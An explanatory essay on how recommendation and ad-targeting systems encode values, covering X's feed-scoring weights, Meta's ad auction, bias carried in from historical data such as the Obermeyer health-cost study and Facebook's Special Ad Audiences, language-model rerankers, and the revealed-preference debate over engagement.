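# Whose values recommendation and ad-targeting systems encode when they learn from past data

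## How recommendation and ad-targeting systems turn past behaviour into rankings

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to them. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, pick the next song or video, arrange news apps and suggest products in online shops. They often work without a search query, so a list is ready when someone opens an app. Online advertising relies on closely related software, but splits the work between the advertiser and the platform, which is the company that runs the site or app. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see an advert, for instance adults living near a certain city. In ad delivery, the platform then chooses which of those people actually see it.

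Recommendation and ad-targeting systems learn from records of past clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, which the industry calls engagement, to estimate what people will do next. A platform holds far more items than anyone could look at, so moving one item up the list pushes others out of sight. Every such system therefore needs standards for ranking one item, or one recipient, above another. These standards are its value criteria, and they affect the rankings whether or not anyone has described them as values.

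### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

Most large recommenders follow a similar design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes it in simplified form, drawing partly on experience inside several platforms. The platform first removes items that break its rules. When a person opens the app, a fast, rough step called candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to between a few hundred and a few thousand. A slower ranking step scores each remaining item, and the highest scorers become the recommendations. Many systems then re-rank the list by comparing the items with one another, so that posts on one topic do not fill the screen.

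X (formerly Twitter) is the best-documented case because it has published large parts of its code since 2023. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of its main feed backwards from the finished timeline to the components that produce it. Each time a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. It adds information to each post, such as the author's verification status and a score for how closely the post matches the user's interests. A ranking model then predicts 15 kinds of response. Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen or that a safety check has flagged. Finally, the software adds adverts and suggested accounts.

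A platform trains its model on its log, in effect a very long table in which each row records that a certain person saw a certain post and whether they replied. The model learns to predict this recorded outcome, called the label. Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible, and the platform then uses it to predict how people will respond to posts they have not yet seen. Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt X's 2023 feed in a simulation, report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that its model used several thousand pieces of information about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. Because the model learns from the log, nobody writes a rule such as "show this person more cycling videos". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan concludes in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute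 essay on the 2023 release, that two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

The classic way to learn from such a log is collaborative filtering, which dates from the 1990s. Suppose Ana and Ben have liked the same eight films, and Ana has also liked a ninth that Ben has not seen. The system recommends the ninth film to Ben. It uses no information about the plot or the actors and relies only on the tendency of people who agreed in the past to agree again. The software treats the log as an almost entirely blank grid, with a row for each person and a column for each item, and estimates the missing entries. One common method gives every person and every item a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a person's list by an item's list reproduces the known entries. The same multiplication then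 gives a guess for each unknown entry. X's code contains a related technique that sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest and uses the resulting similarity scores to find and rank posts. What a person sees therefore depends heavily on what other people did. Someone with little recorded behaviour, or with tastes that few others share, gets guesses based on the behaviour of whoever looks most similar.

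### The feed score

A ranking model of this kind produces several predictions for each post, and a feed needs a single order. The usual solution is a weighted sum. The platform multiplies the predicted probability of each response by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for likes × predicted like rate) + (weight for replies × predicted reply rate) + …

In a simplified example, a model predicts only likes and replies for two posts. It gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 4% chance of each.

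| | Predicted like rate | Predicted reply rate | Score, equal weights | Score, replies weighted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

If likes and replies have equal weight, post A ranks first. Post B overtakes it once a reply counts for more than two likes, and leads by a wide margin when a reply counts for ten. The reader, the posts, and the model's predictions and accuracy are the same in every case.

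X's real weights are similar in size. In 2023 X gave a predicted reply 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. X cut the reply to 5 points in the weights it published in August 2026. Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider analysis, reported that copying a post's link now adds about 20 points, 40 times as many as a like. Post B would outrank post A under both sets of weights, scoring 0.56 to 0.185 with the 2023 weights and 0.22 to 0.10 with the later ones.

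Each predicted response contributes its weight times its probability to a post's score, so these weights alone don't show how much the company cares about each response. People like posts far more often than they reply to them. For post A, a like is ten times as probable as a reply, so a reply needs ten times the weight to contribute as much. Some predictions lower a post's score. Narayanan noted that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to the chance of negative feedback, such as a user marking a post as uninteresting.

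Ranking scores rarely depend on engagement alone. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, distinguishes a core ranking algorithm, which combines the engagement predictions, from the full algorithm, which adds estimates of whether an item belongs to a category such as clickbait or low-quality news. Stray and colleagues list other factors that platforms use, including the credibility of a source and whether an item tends to inspire people.

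### The advert auction

Adverts reach the screen by a different route. When a person opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta, the company that owns both, holds an instant auction among all the adverts whose targeting includes that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

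The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is an estimate of how good the advert's text and images are. Google ranks the adverts it places on other websites in a similar way, by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

An invented example shows the effect of the middle term, the predicted click rate. A college bids 10 units per click for an advert with a quality score of 0.05, and the strongest rival advert has a total value of 0.20. For a person with a predicted click rate of 2%, the college's total is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so its advert appears. For a second person, with a predicted rate of 1%, the total is 0.15, so the rival's advert appears. The college targeted both people and bid the same for both, so the results differed only because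 of the predictions, which were based on the past behaviour of people who resemble them.

Targeting therefore needs to be distinguished from delivery. Targeting defines the eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's criteria, while delivery determines the actual audience, those who see the advert at least once. A difference in make-up between the two audiences, such as in the share of women, is called a skew, and it can arise even if the advertiser chose entirely neutral criteria.

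Advertisers have limited control over the auction. On Meta's platforms, they generally set a budget and a goal, and the company's software bids for each viewer on their behalf. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula and that advertisers see none of them. But the choice of goal still matters because, according to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the calculation includes the probability of reaching that goal. So an advertiser who asks for clicks is asking the platform to look for different people than one who asks for views.

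Google says its auction is fair because each opportunity goes to the advertiser who values it most. This claim is only about fairness between advertisers, and the formula has no term for whether the outcome is fair to the people who do or do not see the advert.

### Four points at which values enter

Choices about what matters enter these systems through whose behaviour the platform recorded, which label the model predicts, how the platform weights the predicted responses, and which constraints it adds.

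Recommendation and ad-targeting systems start with a log of past behaviour. The log covers only people who used the service, and it records the most about those who click and reply often. Someone who reads attentively but never clicks or replies leaves little for a model to learn from. The people in the log also lived in a society with unequal jobs, incomes and housing, and they were responding to what earlier versions of the system showed them.

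The next step is to choose a label. A single log supports many possible labels, each reflecting a different idea of a good recommendation. Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave out whether a user would pause over a post while scrolling. He argued that people pause over things they would never endorse, and that a feed that predicts pauses will fill up with them. X seems to have moved the other way since. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in a more recent version of the code, including how many seconds a person will spend looking at a post.

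A label is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. A click stands in for interest, and interest perhaps for benefit. Stray and colleagues allow for this gap by defining engagement as behaviours in ordinary use of a platform that people *think* correlate with value to somebody. The correlation may be good or poor, and some things that people value, such as having learned something, may leave no trace in the log. A platform needs another way to measure those, such as surveys.

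Judgment is easiest to see in the weights. Li and Gao distinguish estimating how users would react to a post, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. Later data can show that a forecast was wrong, but no data could show that a reply is worth 13.5 points unless someone first says what the points are for. For years outsiders could not see the weights. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights were set to zero because X kept the working values elsewhere, so a reader could learn which responses the system predicted but not how it weighted them.

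The form of the scoring formula is also a choice. In a weighted sum, any type of response can substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that nobody will answer can still reach the top if it is predicted to get enough likes. Li and Gao tested an alternative in a simulation fitted to posts about the 2024 US election. Their rule lowers a post's score when the model predicts few replies and quotations. At a middling setting, it cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources by 5%, whereas roughly three-quarters of the 2,083 alternative sets of weights they tried within the ordinary sum shifted exposure towards those sources. The result comes from simulated users, and the rule did not push down posts with misleading claims any further than other posts. Still, it suggests that the form of the formula can matter more than whether a like counts for 0.5 or 0.7.

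Constraints come last. They include filters, which remove an item whatever its score, and multipliers, which raise or lower the score after the model has done its work. By default X's 2025 code multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and that of a reply by 0.75 again, which leaves such a reply with about 56% of its original score. The 2023 code had a stronger intervention. It multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. In the worked example with replies weighted ten times, a paying author of post A would have jumped from 0.20 to 0.80 among followers, well past post B's 0.44. Among strangers the same post would have reached 0.40 and just missed. (A fourfold score does not mean four times the readers. Narayanan warned that reach depends on a complicated loop between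 users and the algorithm, and that only the company could measure it.)

Bekavac and Mayer found that those explicit boosts no longer run in the 2025 version. Verification status is now one of the inputs to the ranking model, but the code does not reveal how much it influences the ranking. Other constraints depend on Grok, X's large language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text. When X switches them on, Grok labels posts as spam, gore, adult or violent, and filters remove the labelled posts. The released code includes these filters but does not define what counts as spam.

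Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts bids on housing adverts so that the people who see them more closely resemble the people eligible to see them.

### Values promoted, intended and held

To say that a ranking system "encodes values" can mean several things, and disputes about these systems often slide from one to another.

A system promotes a value in effect when its rankings give more room to things that serve that value than another ranking would, such as a chronological feed. Showing this requires comparing the outputs of the two. An intended value is one that somebody meant the system to serve, and the evidence for it lies in design documents, internal arguments and testimony. A held value is something a person or group actually considers important in life, a definition of values that Stray and colleagues borrow. Finding out what people's held values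 are requires asking them, or watching what they do when their choices are meaningful.

The values a system promotes often differ from those its designers intended and those its users hold. X, for example, gives heavy weight to replies. Li and Gao presume that X chose this weight because effortful responses are better evidence of quality than a quick tap, which is a reasonable guess but only a guess. If angry posts also draw many replies, the same weight promotes quarrels, though perhaps nobody at the company wanted them and perhaps few of the people replying would say they value quarrelling. Similarly, an advert auction can show a job mostly to men without anyone having decided that it should.

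It is also a mistake to infer a system's effects from good intentions or from the mere presence of something in its code. X's 2025 release includes a label for a post's political leaning, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment beside it, the label is used only to track metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released code that uses it for ranking. On that evidence, X measures political leaning without favouring one, although unreleased parts of the system could use the label for ranking.

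The first step in working out whose values a ranking system encodes is to establish what it promotes in practice. The next is to ask whether anyone intended that effect and whether the people who see the rankings share those values. This still leaves open who should choose the criteria, and there are four main views. One is that users already choose them through their behaviour, since what people click on and watch shows what they want. The second is that companies should choose, because they build and pay for these systems and lose customers if they choose badly. The third is that each user or community should choose deliberately, by stating preferences or picking among rival ranking systems. The fourth is that the public should decide through laws, regulators or citizens' assemblies, because rankings also affect people who never agreed to them.

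## How historical data carries old inequalities into new recommendations

The inequalities that shaped a platform's log can carry over into new recommendations without anyone intending it, whoever chooses the criteria. This happens in four main ways: the record has gaps, a label measures the wrong thing, some inputs stand in for race or gender, or the training method fits the largest group best. Recommenders built on language models also draw on another historical source, the text those models learned from.

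### Gaps in the record

A system's log records people's responses only to what the system showed them. If a woman never saw an advert for an engineering apprenticeship, the log can't show whether she would have clicked on it. Some systems nevertheless treat a missing response as a weak sign of disinterest, so they count an earlier decision not to show her the advert as evidence about her tastes.

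Thin records cause trouble too. Suppose a platform has shown the advert to 10,000 men, of whom 300 clicked, and to 100 women, of whom 3 clicked. Both click rates are 3%. But the men's true rate almost certainly lies close to 3%, while the women's could plausibly be anything from 0.6% to 8.5%. A cautious system, one that acts on the low end of each range, will keep showing the advert to men and learn little more about women. (Whether such cycles widen differences over time is a separate question.)

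Records can also be skewed because whoever collected them scrutinized some people more than others. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), gives the example of police who stop people with an immigrant background more often. Their files will over-represent those people, and a model fitted to the files will link an immigrant background with crime.

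*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows how much a record can leave out. It covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. At the agency, Barcelona Activa, an analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms and runs them on TalentClue, a commercial platform that filters and orders candidates' profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist from the results. The audit covers seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the handover of the shortlist, and compares the candidates with the city's workforce.

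People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of that workforce, but the records contained none of them. They may never have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have screened them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The agency could not tell which, because it kept no record of the candidates a search left out. A model trained on these records would have no evidence about older workers.

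The audit also found gaps between men and women that the overall totals hid. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates looked different once Galdón-Clavell split the vacancies by pay and hours:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000–24,000 a year | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
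| Over €24,000 a year | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77 compared with men of the same age, though jobs paying under €15,000 showed no gap. The vacancies that analysts matched to women also had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. Candidates from other EU countries reached shortlists at little more than half the rate of Spanish candidates (5.80% against 10.27%), though the audit treats this result as indicative only.

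These numbers are good evidence of unequal outcomes, but they do little to establish the cause. The files had no information on qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% omitted the candidate's gender. TalentClue's matching method was secret, so the audit could not establish whether the platform learns from past hiring. The differences could come from who registered, from the software or from the analysts. The overall gender gap in shortlisting also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved.

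### The wrong label

Complete records don't help if the label is bad, and sometimes the label reflects other people's prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications and trained it on the school's past admission decisions. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the selectors had apparently favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program did the same.

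A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong quantity. The best-documented case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using a large academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

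The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year and treated high cost as a sign of high need. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. All of them had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the difference. The researchers point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination in the health system.

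A simplified example shows how using cost as the label caused the harm. Two patients are equally ill, with the same four chronic conditions. Last year the first patient's care cost $5,000. The second lives far from a clinic and missed several appointments, and their care cost $3,500. The model predicts that each patient's care will cost the same next year as it did last year. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $4,000, so only the first patient gets in. If next year's bills match the predictions, the model has made no error. Lowering the threshold to $3,000 would admit both patients, but it would also admit healthier people who use a lot of care, and the second patient would still rank behind the first. If the label were the number of chronic conditions, the two patients would rank equally.

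The researchers tried this kind of change on the real data. They trained three models in the same way with three different labels, again without race, and looked at the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
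| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label is defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the model trained on the first label and the one trained on the last. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

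Doctors' judgment corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from the same score bands. Changing the label corrected far more. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

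Clicks can also understate some groups' interest more than others'. For instance, people may skip adverts from a trade that interests them because it has rarely hired anyone like them.

### Proxies for deleted information

An obvious remedy is to delete race, gender and similar details from the model's inputs. Kusner and Loftus call this "fairness through unawareness" and list it among the popular definitions of fairness in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020). The hospital software already met this definition. Researchers could test the remedy directly on Facebook, because the company offered advertisers two versions of one tool, with and without the sensitive inputs.

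Facebook's original tool, Lookalike Audiences, takes an advertiser's list of people, such as its current customers, and finds other users who resemble them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts in 2018. Under a 2019 settlement, the company built a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job adverts. This version ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode and a field recording whom a user is "interested in".

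Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave Facebook's Lookalike and Special Ad audience tools the same deliberately skewed lists of people. To test gender, they drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, ranging from all women to all men. They then ran the same generic advert for Google's search engine to each resulting audience and recorded who saw it. With an all-female list, the Lookalike audience was 96.1% women and the Special Ad audience 91.2%. With an all-male list, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. Tests of age gave similar results.

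Facebook does not report race, so the researchers had to estimate it by measuring each new audience's overlap with large lists of Black and White voters in North Carolina. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters included 62.3% of the reachable people on the list of Black voters and 12.3% of those on the list of White voters. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the race results suggestive rather than conclusive.

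They also simulated an employer looking for people similar to its staff, using Facebook employees as the source list. When they aimed a job advert at the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans. Nearly half of the deliveries to the employee-based audience went to men aged 25 to 34.

The tool could do this without a gender field because a model can combine many other details that differ slightly between men and women. Suppose ten habits, such as following a certain page, are each found in 60% of women and 40% of men, and are otherwise unrelated. One habit is weak evidence of gender, but someone with eight of the ten is about 11 times as likely to be a woman as a man (1.5 to the sixth power, since the two missing habits cancel two of the eight). Real habits overlap, which weakens the effect, but large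 platforms can use hundreds or thousands of them. The software looks for people who behave like those on the list, so if everyone on the list is a woman, it will mostly find women, without needing to work out anyone's gender.

Deleting proxies as well is hard, because almost any useful input contains some of this information. In the Barcelona records, for example, candidates with higher education reached shortlists at rates 40–42% lower than high-school graduates, and women made up 58–62% of several degree-level groups. A preference against overqualified candidates would therefore disadvantage women even if sex were not considered explicitly.

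Sapiezynski and colleagues thought Facebook had made the change it agreed to in the settlement, but that the change could not do what people hoped. According to the Justice Department, the US government's 2022 complaint against the company, by then called Meta, alleged that the tool still found people who "look like" others based on protected characteristics. Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts under the same settlement that led it to adjust its bids, according to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

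### The weight of the majority

Training can favour the largest group even when the records are complete, the label is sensible and there are no proxies. Training usually minimises the model's average error, and the people with the most data contribute most to that average.

If 90 people would rate a film 4 stars, 10 would rate it 2, and a model cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to give everyone the same prediction. If training minimises the average squared error, a common choice, the best prediction is 3.8, which is wrong by 0.2 stars for each person in the majority and 1.8 for each in the minority. If training minimises the average absolute error, the best prediction is 4, which is exactly right for 90 people and two stars too high for the other 10. More detailed data would help the model separate the groups, but a small group also supplies fewer examples to learn from.

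Collaborative filtering has this problem when it compresses its grid of people and items. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) analyses a standard compression technique, principal component analysis, which keeps the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the grid. These patterns lacked information about less popular items, and some represented a single popular item rather than what several items have in common. A version that reweighted the items kept more information about people's less common tastes and also improved the recommendations.

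One result is popularity bias, in which a system recommends popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) traces it both to data in which a few items attract most of the attention and to recommenders that amplify this imbalance.

Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, measured which users popularity bias harms. For each of three services, covering music, films and anime, he split 3,000 users into three equal groups by how much they favoured popular items. The results below come from an algorithm that predicts a user's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. "Error" is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5 for films and 1 to 10 for anime. "Lift" is how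 much more popular the recommended items were, on average, than the items users had chosen themselves.

| Taste for popular items | Film error | Film lift | Anime error | Anime lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 64% | 1.37 | 74% |
| Medium | 0.75 | 37% | 1.34 | 22% |
| High | 0.72 | 20% | 1.31 | 8% |

The differences in error are statistically significant but small, less than a tenth of a star for films. The differences in lift are large, and the users who cared least for hits got the strongest push towards them. In music, the same users again had the least accurate predictions but not the highest lift, which Kowald attributes to people playing the same artists repeatedly. The three groups had equal numbers of users, so group size cannot explain the results, but people with unusual tastes share fewer items with everyone else.

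Popularity bias passes on an old inequality when the popularity came from unequal chances. For example, a writer may have many followers because earlier systems promoted similar writers. A bias against a niche taste, such as obscure anime, is not in itself a social injustice.

### Values inherited from text

A recommender built on a language model receives posts or videos as text, along with an instruction such as "rank these posts", and returns them in order. Its standards for what is informative or engaging come from the vast amount of writing used to train it and from later adjustments by the company that made it, so it can rank items on a new service that has no log of clicks.

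Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked three small, freely available models to recommend universities to 360 invented applicants who differed in gender, nationality and economic status. The models had no record of past applicants' behaviour to draw on. Across more than 25,000 recommendations, the models disproportionately favoured institutions in the Global North and often reinforced gender stereotypes. We would expect some tilt towards famous universities, though their fame is partly a product of history.

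The most careful test so far is *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026). It used 10,000 real posts by 1,000 Twitter/X users who had described themselves in a survey. The researchers repeatedly asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose 10 posts out of 100, varying the instruction and the information that came with each post.

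When given only the text, the models more often selected longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. Such posts made up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over but only 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. Authors over 65 were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points among the chosen posts. All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Authors on the left and right gained, while centrists lost 4.9 points. Differences in topic, length and tone explained part of these gaps, but most gaps remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for such features.

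When the models could also see likes, reposts and follower counts, most of the gaps grew, though older authors lost part of their advantage. Adding each author's race, gender, age and other traits then changed little. Removing identity information had also made little difference in the Special Ad Audiences result.

How much each of the two historical sources contributed to the demographic imbalance depended on the instruction. When the models had to choose "controversial" posts, 72% of the imbalance came from the text alone and 15% from engagement and audience figures. For "engaging" posts, 29% came from the text alone and 58% from engagement and audience figures.

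The experiment had no personalisation, and the people who wrote its posts were older and more centrist than X's users in general. Pagan and colleagues also did not trace the models' preferences to particular training text, so some may come from the companies' later adjustments. Another study suggests that those adjustments matter. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) had three models reorder YouTube's suggestions to suit the viewing histories of 97 Americans. When the models were told only to personalise, they narrowed the range of political views in the suggestions. Two of them also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such material before. The third, which declines most openly partisan requests, did not do this when given the same instructions. A platform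 that ranks with another company's language model therefore takes on that company's choices as well as the history in the training text.

### The defence from accuracy

A common reply is that the world is unequal and an accurate model will show it, so anyone who dislikes a correct forecast should change the world rather than fault the model. The hospital software fits this argument well because it was calibrated on cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, their average costs were $35,541 and $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the algorithm could be called unbiased by this measure.

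Accuracy is a strong defence of some predictions. A hospital planning its budget needs to know what patients will cost, and a forecast altered to look fairer would mislead it. The software did not cause the gap in spending either. But accuracy cannot excuse predictions that are less accurate for some people because the data contain few records of them or give more weight to the majority. The defence also may not apply to a language model that ranks long posts about the news higher, because that ranking may not forecast anything that later events could confirm.

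Accurate predictions do not justify the choice of label. The hospital software predicted cost accurately, but the hospital used it to identify sick patients. Checking the predictions against more cost data would not have revealed the problem, because those data contained the same gap in access to care.

Even an exactly correct label leaves questions open. Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would apply for a certain job if everyone saw the advert. A model sorts people into a high-scoring group, of whom 60% would apply, and a low-scoring group, of whom 10% would. These percentages are the same for men and women, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The platform shows the advert only to high scorers.

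| | Would apply | High scorers | Low scorers | Would-be applicants who see the advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 60 | 40 | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| 100 women | 20 | 20 | 80 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Interested women are four times as likely as interested men to miss the advert. A different standard of fairness, equalised odds, would require the two percentages in the last column to match. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that a model cannot meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups that do not differ in the outcome. So a model's result on one standard alone does not prove that it is faulty or fair. Showing the advert only to high scorers gets the employer more applications for its money, but eight interested women never hear about the job. Whether that trade is acceptable does not depend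 on how accurate the scores are.

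## Letting users' behaviour set the criteria

The view that users already choose the criteria through their behaviour rests on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. Paul Samuelson championed a strict version in which a preference is simply whatever a person's choices reveal. On this view, a platform that ranks by predicted engagement passes on its users' values without adding any of its own.

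### The case for behaviour

Defenders of revealed preference first argue that surveys are weak evidence, because people give up nothing by answering and can say what sounds respectable. Someone who asks for more foreign news and then watches football for an hour has given up that hour for the football. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists have usually trusted choices over surveys for similar reasons, since answers may predict behaviour badly or reflect the respondent's guess at what the researcher hopes to hear. Survey answers are also scarce, while users produce engagement data whenever they use a platform.

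There is also a moral argument for ranking by behaviour. A person who enjoys wrestling videos doesn't have to justify them to an editor, and nobody at the company has to decide that opera is better. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects basing political principles on existing preferences, but in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*, she grants that the opposing view comes from respect for people and a reluctance to impose something alien on them.

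Users who dislike a feed can also close the app, and Twitter let people switch to a chronological one. Yet in Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. A defender of revealed preference would see this as evidence that users prefer the engagement-based feed.

All of this depends on how closely people's choices match what they want. A choice is good evidence of a want when the person knows the options, has time to think and could have had something else. Choosing a flat usually comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but pausing over a video of a car crash does not. Whoever interprets the choice also has to do so correctly, and Nussbaum points out that we cannot interpret an action without some idea of the aims behind it. For example, the log records a reply to a post in the same way whether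 the person was expressing thanks or fury.

### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love crisps, or may be unable to stop eating them and hope the host will move the bowl away.

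Their model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which plans ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth spent on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
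- *p* is the chance that an item grabs the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A visit then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps getting grabbed, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those wastes time worth W. Adding up the two phases gives:

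net benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The following invented figures use v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | Still wants more (q) | Item grabs the impulsive self (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| More gripping | 80% | 50% | 6 | 4 |
| Very gripping | 80% | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| Too gripping | 80% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
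| More interesting | 89% | 0% | 9 | 9 |

The "very gripping" and "more interesting" feeds both hold people for nine items, so a platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart, even though one is worth nine times as much to the user as the other. With the "too gripping" feed, the user's reflective self expects a net loss and stops opening the app. The platform would see engagement climb steadily as the feed became more gripping, until the user left.

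This weakens the argument from exit. In the model, people leave only when a visit would do them more harm than good. Here the platform could raise *p* to just short of 83%, where users look at ten items a visit and get almost no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when *p* is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. So when people keep coming back, it shows little more than that, by their own reckoning, they are no worse off than they would be without the service.

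Gripping content can benefit people in this model, because it may also be better content. Suppose the worth of an item rises steadily from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 100%. The net benefit then grows until *p* reaches about 55%, after which it falls, reaching zero at about 90%. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. A long series of instructional videos can hold a viewer for longer than the one short video that would have answered the question. With no impulsive self in the model, if *v* drops to 1.2 while *q* rises to 90%, the average visit doubles in length from five items to ten, but the benefit falls from 5 to 2.

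Engagement is a good guide when no item is very gripping and all items are about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

The model shows that longer use can go with lower welfare, even on a platform that isn't seeking profit, but not how often this happens. It also defines welfare by what the reflective self prefers, and some people would say that an hour of silliness doesn't need to be justified on reflection. Still, experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite suggest that the problem is real. People whom researchers induced to stay off social media did not become less happy, and some became happier.

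### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

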